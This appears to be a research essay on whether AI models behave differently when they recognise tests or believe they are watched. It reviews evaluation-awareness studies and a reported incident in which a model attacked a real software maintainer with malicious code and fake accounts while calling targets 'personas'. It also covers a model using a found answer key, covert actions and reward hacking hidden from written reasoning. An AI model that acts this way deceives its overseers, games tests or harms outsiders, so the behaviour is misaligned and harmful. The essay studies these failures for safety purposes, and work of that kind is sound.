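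When the simulation contained ordinary programming tasks, models could hardly distinguish it from the institute's real programming sessions. The best model identified the simulated session 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models recognised the sabotage scenarios as simulated much more easily, although the surroundings were equally realistic, so the task itself seems to have been the clue. This is hard to avoid, because the situations that worry safety researchers most are often ones that models rarely meet in real use.

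A third method is to look in the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found such signs in about 26% of problems from a programming test and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. These percentages come from different tests, so they can't show exactly how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it, but they suggest that counting mentions misses some cases.

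### From recognising a test to behaving differently

Vishwarupe and colleagues define a quantity much like the observation gap. If *P*_test is how often a model does something in tests and *P*_use is how often it does the same thing in real use, the evaluation differential is

*ED* = *P*_test − *P*_use

In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases and the developer accepts anything up to 10%. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of cases in real use, and the developer has approved a model that is well over the limit. Running more tests would only measure the 5% more precisely. Averaging tests and real use doesn't help either, because with equal numbers of each, a model that behaves well in every test and never in real use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both.

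The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that alter the recognition itself. These are much stronger evidence than a correlation, since a model that recognises more tests may differ from others in many other ways. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people it works for. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and rarer when they introduced reasoning about being tested. Training against covert behaviour also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising tests.

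Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while working on difficult research questions, suspected that the questions came from a published test called BrowseComp, then found the answer key and used it. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated could also take harmful actions because it assumes nobody will be hurt.

"This is a test" can mean that someone is assessing the model's conduct, which resembles having an audience, or that nothing in the situation is real, which resembles playing for imaginary money. A model may respond to these in opposite ways, and asking only whether a transcript is a test doesn't show which one applies.

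UK AISI did not see Claude Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they were aware of being evaluated.

### An attack on a real person, replayed

The information in a prompt can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. If Claude believed the instructions, it was acting at least partly on false information.

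A more serious incident came to light at the UK institute on 28 July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking skills (UK AISI, *Incident Report*). The test deliberately gave models access to the open internet, with some safety filters off. Claude Mythos 5 was tasked with retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. The institute says that no real-world harm resulted.

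During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examines whether mistaking them for part of the exercise explains the attack. In the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet.

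On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. With each version, they let Mythos 5 carry on with the task and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

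With about four added statements about who would be harmed, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the test. But it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added an explicit ban, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

In this replay, Mythos 5 received the information and could use it to answer a question correctly, but did not act on it. This failure differs from the one in the four earlier incidents and from the behaviour of the dictators in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment who avoided learning what their recipients would get. Most dictators in that experiment chose fairly when they could see the consequences.

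Six of the seven models in this part of the study, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often continued the attack even though they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their behaviour.

#### What the models wrote while attacking

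Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people. A correct answer to a direct question about the consequences may therefore show only that the model can work them out when asked, not that it did so during the task.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file doesn't show whether the maintainer is a human or an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model, including less capable ones, so lack of ability is an unlikely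 explanation. As the task went on, it also answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not justify this.

They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they had no access to the details of that training. The edited summaries may also have been confusing. The new statements appeared in the model's own notes, not in instructions from a user, and Mythos 5 sometimes pointed out that they contradicted the rest of the notes. This might explain some hesitation over which statements to rely on, but not why the model drew one conclusion from the notes when it answered questions and behaved in the opposite way when it worked.

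In the replay, the statements about real people and the real internet were false, so a model that recognized the simulation could correctly conclude that its attack would hurt nobody. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay for this reason.

#### One hundred other scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clearly stated target, to find out whether the incident was a fluke. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

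| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
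| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring, because a model that stops when an attack is too difficult might go ahead with an easier one, and a more capable later version might go ahead with the same attack.

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated. It may have attacked only because it recognised the simulation, although the targets were still outside its instructions. Mythos 5 and the other Claude models described their tool results as fabricated in fewer than 10% of runs, and more often described the online services as real than as simulated. Recognition of the simulation therefore can't easily explain Mythos 5's 60%.

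The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but during the task they also raised much more often the possibility that it was a test of their alignment, meaning whether a model acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be such a test in only 2% of runs, although it identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards what the exercise was for. The newer models may attack less because they behave better or because they are better at noticing when someone is checking their behaviour.

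Anthropic found that biased reasoning of this kind has declined across its released models, and attributes the improvement to changes in training. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment, because the models were also recognizing tests more often. An experiment like the one by OpenAI and Apollo could help settle this by changing how much the newer models reason about being tested without changing the task. If the models still declined to attack when they no longer suspected a test, the improvement would probably carry over to real use.

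## Whether the human gap predicts the conduct of models trained on human behaviour

Language models learn from text written by people, and people on average behave better when watched. It is tempting to conclude that the models will too, perhaps by a similar amount. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. People behave better when others can see them.
2. Training on human records gives a model the same disposition, not only the knowledge that people have it.
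3. Later training doesn't remove the disposition, reverse it or make it larger.
4. The model can tell which of its dealings others will see.
5. The size of the gap carries over as well as its direction.

Predicting only that a model will behave better when watched does not require the fifth. But someone who gave each of the other four an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all four together only a 41% chance (0.8⁴). This is the chance that the argument works. A model could have an observation gap even if the argument fails, because it might behave worse unwatched for reasons unrelated to human text.

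The human experiments support the first premise, that people behave better when watched, but only on average. The average effect in the meta-analysis corresponds to an increase of about 14 percentage points in the share of people who do a common act, and roughly one in five true effects was negative. A model that copied human behaviour perfectly would therefore, in some settings, behave worse when watched.

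### Knowing how people behave and behaving that way

A model might predict that people give less in private without doing so itself, just as a detective can predict what a thief will do without wanting to steal.

Predicting people and behaving like them are hardest to separate in models trained directly on human choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and the person's earlier choices. For people left out of the training data, the trained model assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the option the person chose, compared with 56% for the original Llama. When Binz and colleagues used the model's predictions as choices and fed them back in, it also explored a gambling task much as people do.

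But most of Centaur's data concern learning and individual decisions, and Binz and colleagues still planned to add social psychology and economic games. We can therefore learn little from Centaur's success about how audiences affect behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether a good fit to human choices shows human-like thinking, and recommends examining the training data carefully.

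*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) is closer to the subject and uses 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. The resulting model matched the spread of human answers 13% better than GPT-4o. However, most of these participants presumably knew that researchers would read their answers. Another model listed in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) learns from social media posts, which people write for others to read.

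Ordinary training text is also biased towards watched behaviour, because people wrote much of it for readers. There are few records of what people do when nobody can find out, because a record would let others find out. Novels, confessions and court reports describe private conduct, but only the conduct that somebody had a reason to describe.

Suppose people do a good deed 57% of the time when watched and 43% when unwatched, and that 95 of every 100 recorded choices had an audience. A model that copied the average and ignored the audience would do the deed about 56% of the time whether or not it was watched, so it would behave almost as well in private as people do in public. To acquire the human gap, it would have to learn from the five unwatched choices in every hundred that people behave differently without an audience.

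A model may also repeat a famous result without having the disposition behind it. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this with 12 fairly small models and an ultimatum game over 100 points. In one version, rejecting an offer paid 40 points instead of nothing, so a player who wanted points should have rejected any offer below 40. Only one model set its threshold at 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 10 to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the one people use in the ordinary game. It seems to have reproduced the human result even though the new payoffs meant that result no longer made sense. A model could reproduce the effect of an audience in the same way, in games it recognises from the literature but not in an unfamiliar business deal.

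### What later training changes

The further training that turns a model into an assistant rewards answers people approve of. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 pairs of models, one from before this training and one from after, predicted 10,050 choices people had made in multi-round games such as bargaining and repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The earlier version predicted the choices better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

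In single-round games the result reversed, and the later version won the comparison about four times as often as it lost. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the extra training moves a model towards behaviour that people endorse. This helps the model predict people when they follow simple norms, but not when they bluff, retaliate or respond to a partner's record. Reputation depends on such records, so later training may weaken the patterns that matter most here. However, the experiment measured how well models predict people, not how the models themselves would play.

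When models do play, they often depart from human behaviour:

| Behaviour | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Share given in a dictator game | 28% | None of 12 reliably within 5 points |
| Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma | 20% to 50% | All 12 at 7% or less, or at 73% or more |
| First contribution to a common pot | About 50% | 8 of 11 reliably within 10 points |
| Tenth contribution to a common pot | About 15% | None of 11 reliably within 10 points |

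The models Bin Tareaf tested to get these results were all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Larger models differ just as widely. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas.

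Cooperation in OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive versions, while in Google's models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The human text available for training can't have changed enough to explain these opposite trends, so the developers' later choices probably matter more. Size may matter too, since OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

Affonso also recorded cooperation in the last of ten rounds, when the partner still saw the choice but could no longer respond. This removes the consequences but not the audience. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round, but three models differed too much for any single human figure to have predicted them all. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of decisions through round nine and in none in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time at the end. GPT-5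 Nano never exceeded 2.7%, so its cooperation could hardly fall.

#### A model that already splits equally

A newer model leaves even less room for an audience effect, at least in one task. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) placed models in small societies with arbitrary team names and had them divide ten points between two other players, one from each team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, so an audience could have raised the share of equal splits by only about 0.3 percentage points.

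Astra was choosing between two other players, so this was not a dictator game and doesn't show how much Astra would keep for itself. The equal split is also not a fixed habit. In another version, Astra could keep points and first saw an invented history of how the teams had behaved. When the history showed each team favouring its own members, Astra gave 5.6 points more to its own side than to the other. When it showed Astra's team favouring outsiders, Astra gave outsiders 6.7 points more.

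Chen concludes that Astra conforms to what it sees others do, and that it stayed fair in the live societies because its own equal splits helped to set the norm. Claude Opus 5.5 also split equally in the live societies, but it copied favouritism towards its own side much less (0.8 points). Equal splits in one setting are therefore weak evidence of how a model will act when the other players behave badly.

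#### Training that hides misconduct

Later training can also make hidden conduct worse. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of that name, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results.

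During training, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts became 61% rarer. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects a real increase in shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

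Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have seen an improvement while its conduct was getting worse. The training pressure acted on what the model wrote, so it wrote less about its shortcuts. This shows how training can separate visible from hidden conduct without relying on habits learned from humans, and without requiring any concern for reputation or awareness of a reader. It isn't an observation gap in the usual sense, because nobody compared the same task with and without an audience.

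If a model behaves differently when watched, the difference could come from human text or from the rewards that followed in training. To find out, researchers need to know which part of training makes the trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring such effects that could help.

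### Telling seen dealings from unseen ones

A model can have the human disposition and show no gap, because it can't tell when others are watching. Let *h* be the chance that it treats a seen dealing as seen, and *f* the chance that it wrongly treats an unseen one as seen. The gap in its conduct is then

observed gap = (*h* − *f*) × gap with perfect knowledge

If the gap under perfect knowledge is 14 points, *h* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.25, the observed gap is 7 points. A model that always behaved as if it were watched would have no gap.

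The evidence on evaluation awareness suggests that current models can often, but not always, recognise a test. If newer models get better at this, *h* − *f* will rise, and the gap could grow even if the models' dispositions stay the same. A small gap in today's model is therefore not good evidence that its successor will have a small one. To tell when its conduct is being observed at work, an agent would also need to know which customers talk to one another and which records anybody reads, and it may have little information about either.

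### Whether the number carries over

The reasoning models tested by Jung and colleagues showed a gap close to the human average. This is probably a coincidence, because the human figure is an average of very different experiments and the notice given to the models did more than inform them of an audience.

Small changes to a prompt can shift a model's behaviour by much more than either figure. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two options in a prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 points less and Llama 3.1 8B 40 points less. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Rewording the same information had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, but a forecast of 14 points is still of little use for a model as sensitive to option order as Qwen3-14B.

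It is still reasonable to start from the human figures, because nobody has comparable evidence on how models behave across so many kinds of unwatched situation, and models share some of the relevant human tendencies. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that models from several families cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation or played generously. This finding concerns the partners' reputations rather than the models' own, but responding to reputations is half of indirect reciprocity. Wrongly expecting no gap is also the more serious mistake, because it may leave serious misconduct undiscovered, whereas wrongly expecting a gap may lead to some unnecessary checks.

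The argument against using the human gap to predict a model's conduct is that models trained on much the same human text behave so differently. Their cooperation can range from 1.5% to 71.5%, so the text doesn't determine even the starting level of cooperation, and there is little reason to think it determines the effect of an audience. Developers can also measure the gap in a particular model directly, which is easier and more relevant than using results from students and voters.

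Audiences may also want different things from a model than from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou (*Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, 2026) asked 1,153 British adults how appropriate various divisions of £10 were. People judged offers less appropriate when a language model had made them on someone's behalf, though the most common answer stayed the same. Training a model to please such people could make it more generous than they are.

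I think the objections rule out using the human results to predict the size of the gap in a model, but not its direction. The human results are still a good reason to look for a gap.

### An agent whose partners each see part of its record

Suppose a company uses a model to deal with dozens of suppliers and customers. Each of them sees its own dealings with the model and hears about a few others. None of them can see some of the model's conduct, such as whether it used one supplier's confidential prices while bargaining with a competitor.

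Partners who see different parts of the record may also disagree about the agent, and the effect on cooperation depends on how they judge. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge people who had helped or refused to help someone, then simulated populations that used the models' standards. Llama 3.3 70B usually approved of refusing to help people with a bad reputation and disapproved of helping them. When everyone agreed on reputations, its standard led to more cooperation than any other model's. When each member had a separate opinion, cooperation almost disappeared because observers disagreed about whether a refusal was justified.

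Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly judged others by whether they had helped, regardless of whom. Its standard produced only moderate cooperation but was much more robust to disagreement. All the observers in these simulations could see every act, so hidden dealings would be a further problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has 1,000 dealings a year and nobody can check its conduct in 200 of them. It keeps every agreement in the 800 that can be checked and breaks 28 of the 200 that can't, a gap of 14 percentage points. Of those 200, 180 are small dealings, where a broken agreement costs the partner £10, and 20 are large ones, where it costs £10,000.

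| Which unseen agreements the agent breaks | Small | Large | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only small ones | 28 | 0 | £280 |
| Small and large ones equally often (average) | 25.2 | 2.8 | £28,252 |
| All the large ones, then some small ones | 8 | 20 | £200,080 |

The gap is the same in every row, but the harm differs by a factor of more than 700. An agent that loses track of its instructions might break small and large agreements equally often. An agent that avoids serious harm but is careless about small matters would break only small ones. The worst case is an agent that weighs its gain against the chance of discovery, as in the condition *q* > *c*/*b*, because it would break the agreements it gained most from breaking. The human experiments give little evidence about which of these cases to expect, since most of them involved a few pounds or dollars.

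A company could learn more by secretly making some of the unseen dealings checkable. If it picked 20 of the 200 at random, it would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one broken agreement. But finding one breach wouldn't show which row of the table applied, and a random 20 would include only about two of the large dealings. Checking all 20 large ones would be better, provided the agent couldn't tell them from dealings that nobody checks.
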